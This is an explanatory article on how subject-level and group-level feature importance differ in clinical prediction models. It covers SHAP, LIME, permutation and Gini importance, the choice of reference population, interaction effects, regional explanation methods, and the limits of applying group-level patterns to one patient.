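# Subject-level and group-level feature importance in clinical machine learning: why explanations vary between patients

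## What does it mean for a feature to be important, for one patient and for a group?

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses measurements of a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death in hospital or transfer to intensive care. Each input, such as age, heart rate or a laboratory value, is called a feature. Machine learning models can combine hundreds of features in ways that nobody can follow by reading the arithmetic, so developers often publish a ranking of the features by importance along with the model's accuracy.

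Feature importance describes how much each feature matters, either across a whole cohort (group-level or global importance) or to the prediction for one patient (subject-level or local importance). The two rankings can disagree. For example, respiratory rate may rank first for the cohort while low blood pressure ranks first for a particular patient. Some of that disagreement is real, because patients are ill in different ways, and some is noise that would change if someone retrained the model or reran the explanation software. A clinician who sees only one patient's ranking cannot tell real differences from noise.

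### A model that predicts deterioration

Hospital wards use early warning scores to spot patients who are getting worse. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025) describe one such score, eCARTv5, in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. Its test results supported its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration. The model uses 97 features, including vital signs, laboratory values and nursing records, to flag ward patients who are likely to die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

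Training fits the model to patients whose outcomes are already known, here 901,491 admissions to seven hospitals. The building block is the decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the respiratory rate is above 24 or the systolic pressure is below 100, that ends in a risk estimate. A single tree tends to predict poorly, so developers combine many. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the patients, considers only a random subset of the features at each split, and averages the trees' predictions. *MEWS++* describes a random forest that predicts ward deterioration six hours ahead. eCARTv5 uses gradient boosting, which grows the trees one after another so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

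The random choices in a forest come from a random number generator, and the random seed is the number that starts it. Training on the same data with the same seed produces the same forest, but changing the seed produces a different one that is usually about as accurate.

Developers also need to know how well a model performs on patients it was not fitted to. In five-fold cross-validation, they split the patients into five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing. Churpek and colleagues used this method to choose the settings of their trees, then tested the finished model at 21 other hospitals. They measured its AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen case with deterioration higher than one without. The model's AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for the widely used National Early Warning Score.

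The published ranking is group-level. The highest respiratory rate of the past 24 hours comes first, followed by the concentration of oxygen that staff are delivering, the lowest systolic pressure of the past 24 hours, and heart rate. *Development and multi-database validation of machine learning models for 28-day mortality prediction* gives a subject-level example for one intensive-care patient with chronic lung disease and high blood pressure in the lungs. The model's baseline prediction of death was 0.2332, and for this patient it predicted 0.086. A heart rate of 103 and a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL raised the prediction, but an age of 65, the absence of acute kidney injury and several other features together lowered it by more. An attribution is the number a feature receives for its part in one prediction, and an explainer is the method that computes attributions from a trained model.

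*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek, 2020) gives three reasons for wanting explanations in medicine: to check that a model is sound, to justify decisions to colleagues and patients, and to find new medical leads. Developers and researchers mostly want group-level importance, to check models and find leads, while a clinician treating a patient wants subject-level importance. In an example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the lack of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor then decides whether to believe the prediction.

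Developers can use attributions for single cases too. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, took a model that predicts how long hospital procedures last and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The fault was not visible in the model's overall error, but when they divided the error among the features for each case, the plot for one of the rooms showed when the fault began. Markus and colleagues judged in 2020, however, that explanations had not yet been proven to improve care.

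### Dividing one prediction among its features

The breakdown of the intensive-care patient's risk came from SHAP, a family of explainers that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. The features are the players. The payoff is the gap between this patient's prediction and an average one. For feature *i* the rule is

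$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here φ*ᵢ* is the attribution for feature *i*, *F* is the set of all features and |*F*| is their number. The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. The term *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known, so the bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added. The fraction weights each change by the probability that exactly the features in *S* come before *i* when the patient's features are revealed one at a time in random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature brings, over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. The averaging is needed because the change can depend on what is already known. For example, low blood pressure may add more to the predicted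 risk when fast breathing is already known.

Most models cannot run with features missing, so *v*(*S*) needs a definition. A common one fills the gaps from a reference population, a set of patients whose values stand in for the absent features (SHAP's software calls it background data):

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\bigl(x_S,\;r^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

The model *f* runs once for each of the *n* reference patients, using this patient's own values for the features in *S* and the reference patient's values, *r*⁽ᵏ⁾, for the rest. *v* is the average prediction over the reference population, called the base value, when *S* is empty, and this patient's actual prediction when *S* contains every feature.

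An invented model with two features gives every patient a baseline risk of 4%, then adds 6 percentage points for fast breathing, 5 for low blood pressure, and another 10 if the patient has both. Our patient has both, so the model predicts a risk of 25%. Of the ten patients in the reference population, eight have neither sign, one has only fast breathing, and one has only low blood pressure.

| What is known about the patient | Average prediction |
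| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5.1% |
| Fast breathing only | 11.5% |
| Low pressure only | 10.6% |
| Both | 25.0% |

Fast breathing adds 6.4 points if it comes first and 14.4 if it comes second, an average of 10.4. Low pressure adds 5.5 or 13.5, an average of 9.5. The two attributions sum to 19.9, the difference between the base value and the patient's prediction.

Lundberg and Lee call that exact sum local accuracy. They proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature contributions, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem determines how to divide the credit once *v* is fixed, but not which *v* to use.

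Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say the choice of the value function *v* is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods. Filling in the unknown features from a reference population mixes one patient's values with another person's, and the combination can be impossible, such as a systolic pressure below the diastolic. Averaging only over patients who match on the known features avoids impossible combinations, but requires estimating how all the features vary together. The two definitions generally give different attributions unless the features are independent. Changing the reference population also changes the attributions.

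Computing the sum term by term is impractical for eCARTv5, whose 97 features give 2⁹⁶ sets *S* (about 8 × 10²⁸) for each feature. General-purpose versions of SHAP sample from these sets, which introduces error. For tree-based models, Lundberg and colleagues found an algorithm that computes the exact values in reasonable time.

In a linear model with independent features, the whole sum collapses. If the prediction is *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …, then

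$$\phi_i=w_i\,(x_i-\bar x_i)$$

where *x̄ᵢ* is the average of feature *i* in the reference population. Revealing feature *i* replaces *wᵢx̄ᵢ* with *wᵢxᵢ* whatever else is known, so every bracket in the Shapley formula is the same and the weights no longer matter. The base value is the model's prediction for a patient who is average on every feature. Say the coefficient for respiratory rate is 0.1 per breath per minute and the average rate is 18. A patient breathing 28 times a minute gets an attribution of 1.0. A patient breathing 18 times gets zero, although the model and its coefficient are the same for both.

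### Fitting a simple model around one patient

LIME, the explainer that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, works by imitation. It needs nothing from the original model except its outputs.

1. Generate random variations of the patient's record, each with some of the values changed. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 variations when they timed the method.
2. Run the original model on every variation and keep the predictions.
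3. Weight each variation by its closeness to the real patient. The weight falls off exponentially with the square of the distance, at a rate that the user sets.
4. Select a handful of features and fit a linear model to the weighted predictions.
5. Report that linear model's coefficients as the attributions.

Explaining a prediction with a linear model relies on the risk surface being roughly flat near the patient, even if it is complicated overall. If the surface bends sharply even there, the linear model will describe it badly, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model fits.

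LIME's attributions need not add up to the patient's prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that the difference from SHAP lies in the settings. With one particular weighting of the variations and no penalty for complexity, the same kind of regression returns Shapley values, and they named this version Kernel SHAP. LIME's usual weights are a matter of judgement. LIME also generates the variations at random, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts among the method's sources of uncertainty.

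### Ranking features for a cohort

The most direct route to a group-level ranking is to compute SHAP values for every patient, drop the signs, and average:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\bigl|\phi_j^{(p)}\bigr|$$

*Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients* gives such a ranking for a random forest, with the ratio of blood oxygen saturation to supplied oxygen first, then respiratory rate and temperature. Dropping the signs before averaging prevents a feature from scoring zero when it raises the risk of half the patients and lowers that of the other half by the same amount.

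In *A novel use of AI for prediction of clinical deterioration*, Kauffman, Lazarević and colleagues (2026) averaged each feature's signed effects across patients to preserve their direction. Pulse and respiratory rate ranked highest in their model by both this measure and the modelling software's own importance score. Systolic pressure ranked fourth by the software's score but fell below age in the signed averages, perhaps because its effects in different patients partly cancelled.

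The mean absolute SHAP value combines how many patients a feature affects with how strongly it affects them, which a clinician would want to know separately. A laboratory value that shifts every patient's risk by 1 point has the same mean as one that shifts the risk of one patient in fifty by 50 points and doesn't affect the others. Lundberg and colleagues found the second pattern in a mortality model fitted to data from 14,407 Americans, where many medical tests had low group-level importance but very large attributions for a few people. They recommend plotting every patient as a dot.

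Researchers can also average feature importance within subgroups. Guay, Charlebois-Plante and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Magnetic Resonance Imaging Brain Age Investigation in Athletes*, did this for a model that estimates brain age from a scan. The size of the third ventricle was the most important feature for the 24 athletes with persistent symptoms after concussion and the third most important for the 26 without. After correction for multiple tests, none of the top 15 features had SHAP values that differed significantly between the groups, so the difference in rank may be due to chance.

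Permutation importance is the rise in a model's error when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among a set of patients, so that each patient receives, for example, someone else's respiratory rate. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) expresses it as a ratio: 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the error. Because the result of a single shuffle depends partly on chance, analysts often repeat it. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study from outside medicine, uses 30 repeats. *Glucose-to-potassium ratio has a non-linear J-shaped association with acute kidney injury risk* applies permutation importance to a random forest for patients with brain injury. Mechanical ventilation, admission weight and a severity score rank highest, and the glucose-to-potassium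 ratio ranks sixteenth.

Random forests also have their own importance score, computed as the trees grow. Each split is meant to separate patients who deteriorate from those who do not. The Gini impurity measures how mixed a set of patients is, and equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) if a share *p* of them deteriorated. For example, if 20 of 100 patients deteriorated, the impurity is 0.32. If a split on respiratory rate then puts 25 patients in one group, 15 of whom deteriorated, and 75 in another, 5 of whom did, the average impurity, weighted by group size, falls to about 0.21. This decrease of about 0.11, multiplied by the share of the tree's patients who reach the split, is added to the score for respiratory rate. A feature's Gini importance is the sum of these scaled decreases within each tree, averaged over the trees.

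The Gini score is very quick to compute, but it has a known bias. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, showed that random forest importance is unreliable when features differ in scale or number of categories, as clinical features nearly always do. A continuous feature can be split in many places, so it has more chances to look useful by luck. It can outrank a yes-or-no feature that separates the patients equally well, as *An Introspective Comparison of Random Forest-Based Classifiers* points out. Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, offer a corrected version that is nearly as fast.

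Boosted trees have a similar built-in score, and eCARTv5's published ranking uses this type of score. The top features by built-in score are often much the same as those by other measures. Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021) compared the built-in ranking with a SHAP ranking for a boosted-tree model of 1,534 stroke patients in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, and 18 of the top 20 features were the same. The order of features is less consistent across models. In *Machine learning algorithm to predict mortality*, a study of intensive-care patients on continuous dialysis, blood pH ranks first and white cell count second in a random forest, but the two swap places in boosted trees.

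### What each measure responds to

Suppose a model has accidentally learned to use the last digit of the patient's record number. The digit changes predictions, so its mean absolute SHAP value is above zero. Among new patients, the digit is unrelated to the outcome and to every other feature, so shuffling it doesn't change the expected error, and its permutation importance is zero apart from chance. In a forest, the digit's Gini score would be above zero, because the score counts splits that seemed to help on the training patients. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. SHAP averages measure effects on predictions. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that they ignore patients' actual outcomes. Permutation importance measures effects on accuracy. The Gini score describes how a particular forest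 grew and isn't specific to any patient.

A feature can have high permutation importance even if it carries no information about the disease. Ewald and colleagues construct a case with two identical features, both unrelated to the outcome, and a model that predicts the first minus the second. The prediction is always zero, and the mean squared error is 1. When the first feature is shuffled, the two no longer match and the error rises to 3, so the first feature appears important.

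Ewald and colleagues also separate three questions a doctor with a panel of biomarkers might have: whether a marker is associated with the disease, whether it adds anything once all the others are known, and whether some chosen set of others could replace it. No single importance score is enough to answer more than one of these. Kauffman and colleagues came close to testing the second directly, for a group of features, by retraining their model without its four leading ones (pulse, respiratory rate, body mass index and diastolic pressure). The area under the precision–recall curve, an accuracy measure suited to uncommon outcomes, fell from 0.738 to 0.655. A model with only those four features reached 0.582, so they held less useful information than all the lower-ranked features combined.

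All of these measures describe a model, and none of them shows by itself what causes disease. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that the usual misunderstanding arises when engineers give a ranked list of features to clinicians or other decision-makers, who want to know what would happen if they intervened. Sarpong and Commey state that most attributions measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that they become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, assumptions that studies rarely state.

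A treatment's importance to a prediction does not show how it affects the patient. In *A machine learning model for predicting short-term in-hospital mortality*, which covers heart-attack patients who also have chronic lung disease, beta-blocker use ranks first of eight features, and patients who did not receive the drugs have a higher predicted risk. The drugs may have protected the patients who received them, or doctors may have withheld them from the sickest patients, since very low blood pressure is a reason not to give them. The ranking would look the same in either case. Delivered oxygen, which ranks second in eCARTv5, is a clearer example. Staff increase it because a patient is struggling to breathe, and reducing it to lower the risk score would harm the patient.

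## Why can one patient's ranking differ from the group's under the same model?

A patient's feature ranking can differ from the cohort's even when the model stays fixed and the explainer computes every attribution exactly. Any such difference is real, because neither retraining nor approximation error could have caused it.

### A rare feature and a common one

A hypothetical model uses two features, age and a rare blood marker, to predict death in a cohort of ten patients. Its output is the log-odds of death, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of dying to the probability of surviving. Like many clinical models, it adds up effects on this scale. Each year of age adds 0.06, and carrying the marker adds 3. Five patients are 50 years old and five are 70, and one of the 70-year-olds carries the marker.

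The model is linear, so each feature's attribution is its coefficient times the patient's value minus the average value, with the subtraction done first. The average age is 60, so the older patients get +0.6 and the younger ones get −0.6. One patient in ten has the marker, so its average value is 0.1. The carrier gets 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7, and everyone else gets 3 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.3.

| Patients | Age | Marker |
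| --- | --- | --- |
| The carrier, aged 70 | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| Four other 70-year-olds | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Five 50-year-olds | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Age ranks first for the group, but the marker ranks first for the carrier. The carrier's attribution of 2.7 for the marker multiplies the odds of death by about 15, while the 0.6 for age multiplies them by 1.8. The model uses the same coefficients for all ten patients, so their rankings can differ even if their bodies work the same way.

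In this cohort the other nine patients agree with the group ranking, but a group ranking can also disagree with most of its members. If a share *p* of patients carries a marker with coefficient *w*, its mean absolute attribution is

$$p\cdot w(1-p)+(1-p)\cdot wp=2wp(1-p)$$

With three carriers among twenty patients, the marker's mean absolute attribution is 0.765, which makes it the cohort's top feature, ahead of age. For the 17 patients without the marker (85% of the cohort), its attribution is only −0.45, so age still ranks first.

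In Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model, when a laboratory test had a rare, large effect, it always raised the predicted risk. They suggest this is because out-of-range results can reveal many ways to die early, while there are few ways to live exceptionally long. If so, the patients a cohort ranking describes least accurately are probably among those at raised risk.

### When a feature changes direction

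A model could output *x*₁ times *x*₂, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. For instance, *x*₁ could record whether a patient takes a drug, and *x*₂ which of two gene variants the patient has.

With neither feature known, the average output is 0. Learning *x*₁ alone leaves it at 0, because *x*₂ is as likely to be +1 as −1, and the same holds for learning *x*₂ alone. Whichever feature comes first therefore adds nothing, and whichever comes second adds the whole product. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature half:

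$$\phi_1=\phi_2=\tfrac{1}{2}\,x_1x_2$$

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output | Attribution for *x*₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |

The patients in the first two rows have the same value of *x*₁, but that value raises the output for one and lowers it for the other. The signed average of this effect is zero both over the whole cohort and among the patients with *x*₁ = +1. That average makes *x*₁ look irrelevant, although computing the output requires it. The mean absolute value, 0.5, preserves the size of the effect but not its direction.

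Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, proved that the equal split is general. When SHAP fills in missing features from a reference population, each feature receives its own separate effect, plus half of every two-way interaction it takes part in, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. These parts can cancel. In their example, the model is *x*₁ + *x*₂ + 2*x*₁*x*₂, and the features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3. For a person with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −0.7, the separate effect of *x*₁ is +0.4 and its share of the interaction is −0.4, so its attribution is zero even though the model uses *x*₁.

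Cancellation also lowers the mean absolute SHAP value, because analysts add the parts together before taking the absolute value. Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each part first.

In the real examples from Lundberg and colleagues, interactions change the size of an effect more than its direction. A systolic pressure of 180 raises the predicted mortality of younger people more than that of older people. In their kidney disease model, a high white cell count matters more when blood urea nitrogen is also high. Lundberg and colleagues also offer a version of SHAP that reports each feature's separate effect and each pair's interaction for every patient. This version would remove the ambiguity, but a model with 97 features, such as eCARTv5, has 4,656 pairs, too many for a clinician to read.

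### Compared with whom?

So far the reference population has been the whole cohort. Suppose instead that an analyst explains the predictions for the 70-year-olds by comparing them only with one another. Their average age is 70, so age contributes nothing. One in five of them carries the marker, so the marker's average value rises to 0.2.

| Patient | Reference population | Age | Marker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
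| 70-year-old without the marker | All ten patients | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| 70-year-old without the marker | The five 70-year-olds | 0 | −0.6 |
| The carrier | All ten patients | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| The carrier | The five 70-year-olds | 0 | +2.4 |

The model and its predictions are unchanged, but the ranking has reversed for the four patients without the marker. Both rankings are correct. One explains why a patient's risk differs from the cohort average, and the other explains why it differs from the average for people of the same age.

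*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) also describes Shapley values as explaining why a prediction differs from the average, and adds that the average may not match any real case. None of the ten patients here is at the cohort's average log-odds; they differ from it by +3.3, +0.3 or −0.9.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, trained a neural network on a US health survey to predict death within 15 years, then explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man using two reference populations. When he was compared with the whole survey population, age and sex received much of the attribution. When he was compared only with older men, the attribution for sex disappeared, age mattered less, and physical activity became much more important. Chen and colleagues advise defining reference populations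 by meaningful features that patients cannot change, such as age and sex.

In their tests, the matched attributions were clearly better at identifying the features that moved older men's predictions. But the tests replaced removed features with the averages for older men, so the results depend on that comparison and don't show that it is the right one to make.

For some models, comparing a patient with similar people is clearly more useful. The clock in *A sex-adjusted 7-biomarker clinical aging clock for translational preventative medicine* (Meyer, Mejia and colleagues, 2025) estimates a person's biological age from six blood measurements and sex. The SHAP reference population for each patient consists of people within about two and a half years of the patient's age. Without that restriction, much of a 70-year-old's explanation would describe ordinary differences between older and younger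 adults.

The comparison group can be chosen by outcome as well as by age. *Do not explain without context* (2021) gives the example of a loan applicant who defaulted. The importance of each feature depends on whether the applicant is compared with all applicants, those who repaid or those who defaulted. A hospital could likewise compare a patient only with survivors. Matching the comparison group to the patient on a feature removes most of that feature's attribution by design, so a reader who doesn't know about the matching could conclude that the feature is unimportant.

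In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) regard SHAP's dependence on other patients as a defect. They simulated three groups of patients, A, B and C, with two measurements per patient, *x*₁ and *x*₂. In the first dataset, the outcome is *x*₁ + 0.2*x*₂ for everyone. In the second, it is *x*₁ − 0.05*x*₁*x*₂ for group C and unchanged for A and B. For a patient at the centre of group A, SHAP's attribution for *x*₁ was higher in the second dataset and its attribution for *x*₂ changed from positive to negative, although the relationship between the measurements and the outcome around this patient was the same in both.

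An alternative method, VARSHAP, replaces the reference population with small random changes to the patient's own values. It keeps the Shapley formula but defines *v*(*S*) as the variance of the predictions when the features in *S* stay fixed and the others vary. A feature is important if fixing it removes a lot of variance. VARSHAP's and LIME's attributions for the patient in group A were both more consistent across the two datasets.

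Gajewski and colleagues also tested eight versions of VARSHAP, SHAP and LIME on three public datasets, one of them clinical (Parkinson's disease). The best VARSHAP versions ranked 3.39 on average, compared with 3.74 for Kernel SHAP with a reference population drawn from the data. VARSHAP led on most measures of robustness and simplicity, but it did not lead on any of the six measures of faithfulness to the model.

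The best argument for keeping the reference population comes from what VARSHAP does to a linear model. With independent random changes, the attribution for feature *i* is

$$\Phi_i=-w_i^2\,\alpha\,\sigma_i^2$$

where *σᵢ*² is the feature's variance in the training data and *α* sets the size of the changes. The patient's own value does not appear. In the ten-patient example the variances are 100 for age and 0.09 for the marker, so the attributions are −0.36*α* and −0.81*α* for all ten patients. The marker ranks first for everyone, and nothing in the carrier's explanation distinguishes the carrier from the other nine. Nor has the population gone away, since it still sets the size of the random changes.

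SHAP's behaviour in the simulation is also defensible. When group C starts to respond differently, the comparison patients have changed, so an explanation of how one patient differs from them can reasonably change too. VARSHAP measures how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the patient's values. That would help someone decide which measurement to repeat, but it can't explain why this patient's risk is higher than other people's.

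### Between the patient and the cohort

The cohort's ranking doesn't show which features matter most for the carrier, but nobody can read thousands of separate explanations. An intermediate option is to look for groups of patients with similar explanations.

Clustering the patients' attributions can find them. Lundberg and colleagues did this with their mortality model and found groups of people with similar risk for similar reasons. Attributions are easier to cluster than raw measurements such as age and creatinine because they share a unit. A feature that the model ignores has an attribution of zero for everyone, so it cannot influence the groups. The ten patients above would fall into three clusters, matching the first three rows of their table.

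*Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* credits the idea of clustering patients this way to a study of COVID-19 symptoms by Cooper and colleagues, and work in other diseases has followed. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* clustered the signed attributions of 3,016 hospital patients who fell and whom the model had flagged beforehand, then applied the cluster centres to flagged patients in held-out data. The clustering excluded patients whose falls the model had missed, so the profiles cover only the kinds of fall the model can already predict.

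Most clustering algorithms will return groups even if patients vary smoothly, so the groups need checking. *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes*, a study of women with migraine, tested the stability of its clusters on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. It also repeated the clustering within a narrow age band, to see whether the clusters only reflected age, and compared the original clusters with ones built from raw measurements.

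Regional explanations instead group patients by their measurements, splitting them where a feature's effect changes. The model *x*₁ times *x*₂ needs only one split, on *x*₂. The model reduces to *x*₁ for patients with *x*₂ = +1 and to −*x*₁ for the others, so within each region, raising *x*₁ always moves the output in the same direction. If the reference population comes from the same region as the patient, the explanation attributes the whole output to *x*₁ and none to *x*₂.

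*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) finds such regions with a decision tree. For every candidate split, it computes two kinds of attribution, one that leaves interactions out and one that counts them in full, with the reference population restricted to the region. It keeps the split that brings the two attributions closest together, then repeats the search inside each part until the tree reaches its maximum depth or the regions become too small.

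Herbinger and colleagues demonstrated the method on hourly bicycle rentals rather than patients. The tree separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon. After three levels of splits, the disagreement caused by interactions had fallen to between 3% and 6% of its original size. They note that the method works best when effects change abruptly. If the effect of blood pressure weakens gradually with age, a tree would need many narrow age bands to describe it.

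R-LOCO, another regional method, is based on a different criticism of SHAP. In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) consider a model with six independent features, each between −1 and 1. The output is *x*₁ + *x*₂ when *x*₆ is zero or below, and *x*₃ + *x*₄ when it is above zero. A similar clinical model would use one pair of laboratory values for patients on a ventilator and another pair for everyone else.

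For a patient with a negative *x*₆, changing *x*₃ has no effect on the prediction. SHAP still gives *x*₃ an attribution equal to a quarter of its value, because *x*₃ comes before *x*₆ in half of the possible orders, and until *x*₆ is known there is a 50% chance that the model uses *x*₃. By the same reasoning, *x*₁, which the model does use, gets three quarters of its value. If *x*₁ is 0.2 and *x*₃ is 0.8, their attributions are 0.15 and 0.20, so the unused feature ranks higher. Amoukou and Brunel proved that exact Shapley values can produce this result in any model made of separate linear pieces, even with independent features.

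R-LOCO (regional leave-out-covariates) works as follows.

1. Train one model on all the features, then another for each feature with that feature left out.
2. For each patient and each feature, calculate how much better the full model predicts the outcome than the model without the feature. Every patient now has a list of importance scores.
3. Cluster the patients by these lists.
4. Average the scores within each cluster. The averages are the attributions for all its members.
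5. Assign a new patient to the cluster whose members have the most similar measurements, and report that cluster's averages.

The main test used three artificial models whose active features are known for every case. The scores below are the share of each method's top-ranked features that the model was using, over 50 runs. They exclude the features that switch the model between regions, such as *x*₆.

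| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Pieces with interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Leave-one-out scores for the whole cohort | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

R-LOCO clearly did best, but on models with the sharply separated regions it is designed to find. The gap between R-LOCO's first two rows comes from imperfect clustering and is widest where features interact.

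The 41% for SHAP is hard to reconcile with the formula. Exact Shapley values give the features the linear model uses three times the weight of the unused ones, so used features should take about 80% of the top places. Amoukou and Brunel identify a real fault, but it probably changes rankings less often than this test suggests.

Another test of R-LOCO, on public diabetes and California housing data, set each method's top-ranked features to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Zeroing R-LOCO's choices worsened predictions most on the diabetes data, and on the housing data for the top three features. Averaging SHAP values within clusters did no better than ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data, which counts somewhat against the patient clusters described above. The test is limited because zero can be an impossible value for a clinical measurement, and a model's response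 to impossible patients is weak evidence about its predictions for real ones.

R-LOCO gives every patient in a cluster the same ranking, and its standard scores have no sign, so it cannot detect the reversal in the model *x*₁ times *x*₂. Leaving out either feature produces a squared error of 1 for every patient, so all the lists are identical and clustering cannot separate the patients. Amoukou and Brunel acknowledge a nearly identical failure and propose adding the signed change in the prediction to each list. In the product model, that separates patients with an output of +1 from those with −1. But a patient with values (+1, −1) still gets the same list as one with (−1, +1), although raising *x*₁ lowers the output for the first and raises it for the second. A tree that splits on *x*₂, as GRANITE's can, separates them.

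## Does what holds across patients hold within one patient?

An attribution explains why a model gave a patient a particular score. The patient may want to know what makes the illness better or worse from one week to the next. If the model was trained on one record per person, its attributions can explain only the score, because the data show how patients differ from one another but not how any of them changes.

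A relationship that holds across patients can reverse within one patient. Suppose three people with chronic pain record how many painkillers they take each day and rate their pain that evening from 0 to 10.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | 1 tablet, pain 4 | 2 tablets, pain 3 | 3 tablets, pain 2 |
| Patient B | 3 tablets, pain 7 | 4 tablets, pain 6 | 5 tablets, pain 5 |
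| Patient C | 5 tablets, pain 10 | 6 tablets, pain 9 | 7 tablets, pain 8 |

On any one day, people who take more tablets have more pain, by 1.5 points per tablet. But within any one person, each extra tablet is associated with 1 point less pain.

A linear model trained on the day-2 records predicts pain as 1.5 times the number of tablets, which is correct for all three patients that day. On day 3, patient B takes five tablets instead of four. The model's prediction rises from 6 to 7.5, and the tablets get an attribution of +1.5 relative to the day-2 average of four tablets, but B's pain falls to 5. A model fitted to B's own three days would give the fifth tablet an attribution of −1.

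Collecting more days per patient doesn't solve the problem by itself. A single line fitted to all nine records still rises by 1 point per tablet, because the differences between patients outweigh the changes within them. Subtracting each patient's own averages first gives the correct slope of −1. That slope is still only an association, and it could turn positive if patients took extra tablets on their worst days.

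### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if statistics calculated across many people at one moment match those calculated for one person over a long time. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* describes a spreadsheet with 100 people as rows and 100 occasions as columns. In an ergodic process, the average of a column equals the average of a row. If smoking were ergodic and 20% of a population smoked, everyone would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

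Ergodicity requires that the same statistical model describes every person (homogeneity) and that averages and patterns stay constant over time (stationarity). Both are unlikely in illness because patients differ and diseases progress.

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, give typing as an exception to ergodicity. Fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because they have more practice, but any given typist makes more errors when typing faster. They then measured how far people depart from group patterns in six existing datasets of repeated measurements, five of mood and symptom ratings and one of heart rate and its variation with breathing. In the first dataset, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their state four times a day for 30 days.

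Fisher and colleagues calculated correlations both within and across people. For example, they correlated worry with depressed mood over each person's records, and then across people for each occasion. The average correlation within people was close to the average across people in four of nine such comparisons. Worry and depressed mood were among the other five, with an average correlation of 0.71 across people and 0.40 within them. Correlations for individual people ranged from −0.11 to 0.89, so in some people the two hardly moved together.

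In all nine comparisons, the correlations varied more from person to person than from occasion to occasion. The standard deviation was 2.09 to 4 times as large, and 2.84 times on average. (The paper's abstract calls this the variance, but variances would differ by a factor of about 4 to 16.)

The ratio is a poor measure of how much people really differ, though. Most of the occasions in a sample involve the same people, so their correlations were likely to resemble one another. A better yardstick is the spread that chance alone would produce if everyone had the same true correlation *r*. With *n* independent records per person, its standard deviation is roughly

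$$\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Fisher and colleagues correlated worry with depressed mood within each person, after removing the carry-over from one record to the next. The correlations averaged 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.21 across people. With about 130 records per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.08, so it accounts for only about a seventh of the variance between people. By the same calculation, chance accounts for between a quarter and a half of the variance in the two samples with 30 to 60 records per person. The differences between people look mostly real in the first sample but are much less certain in the other two.

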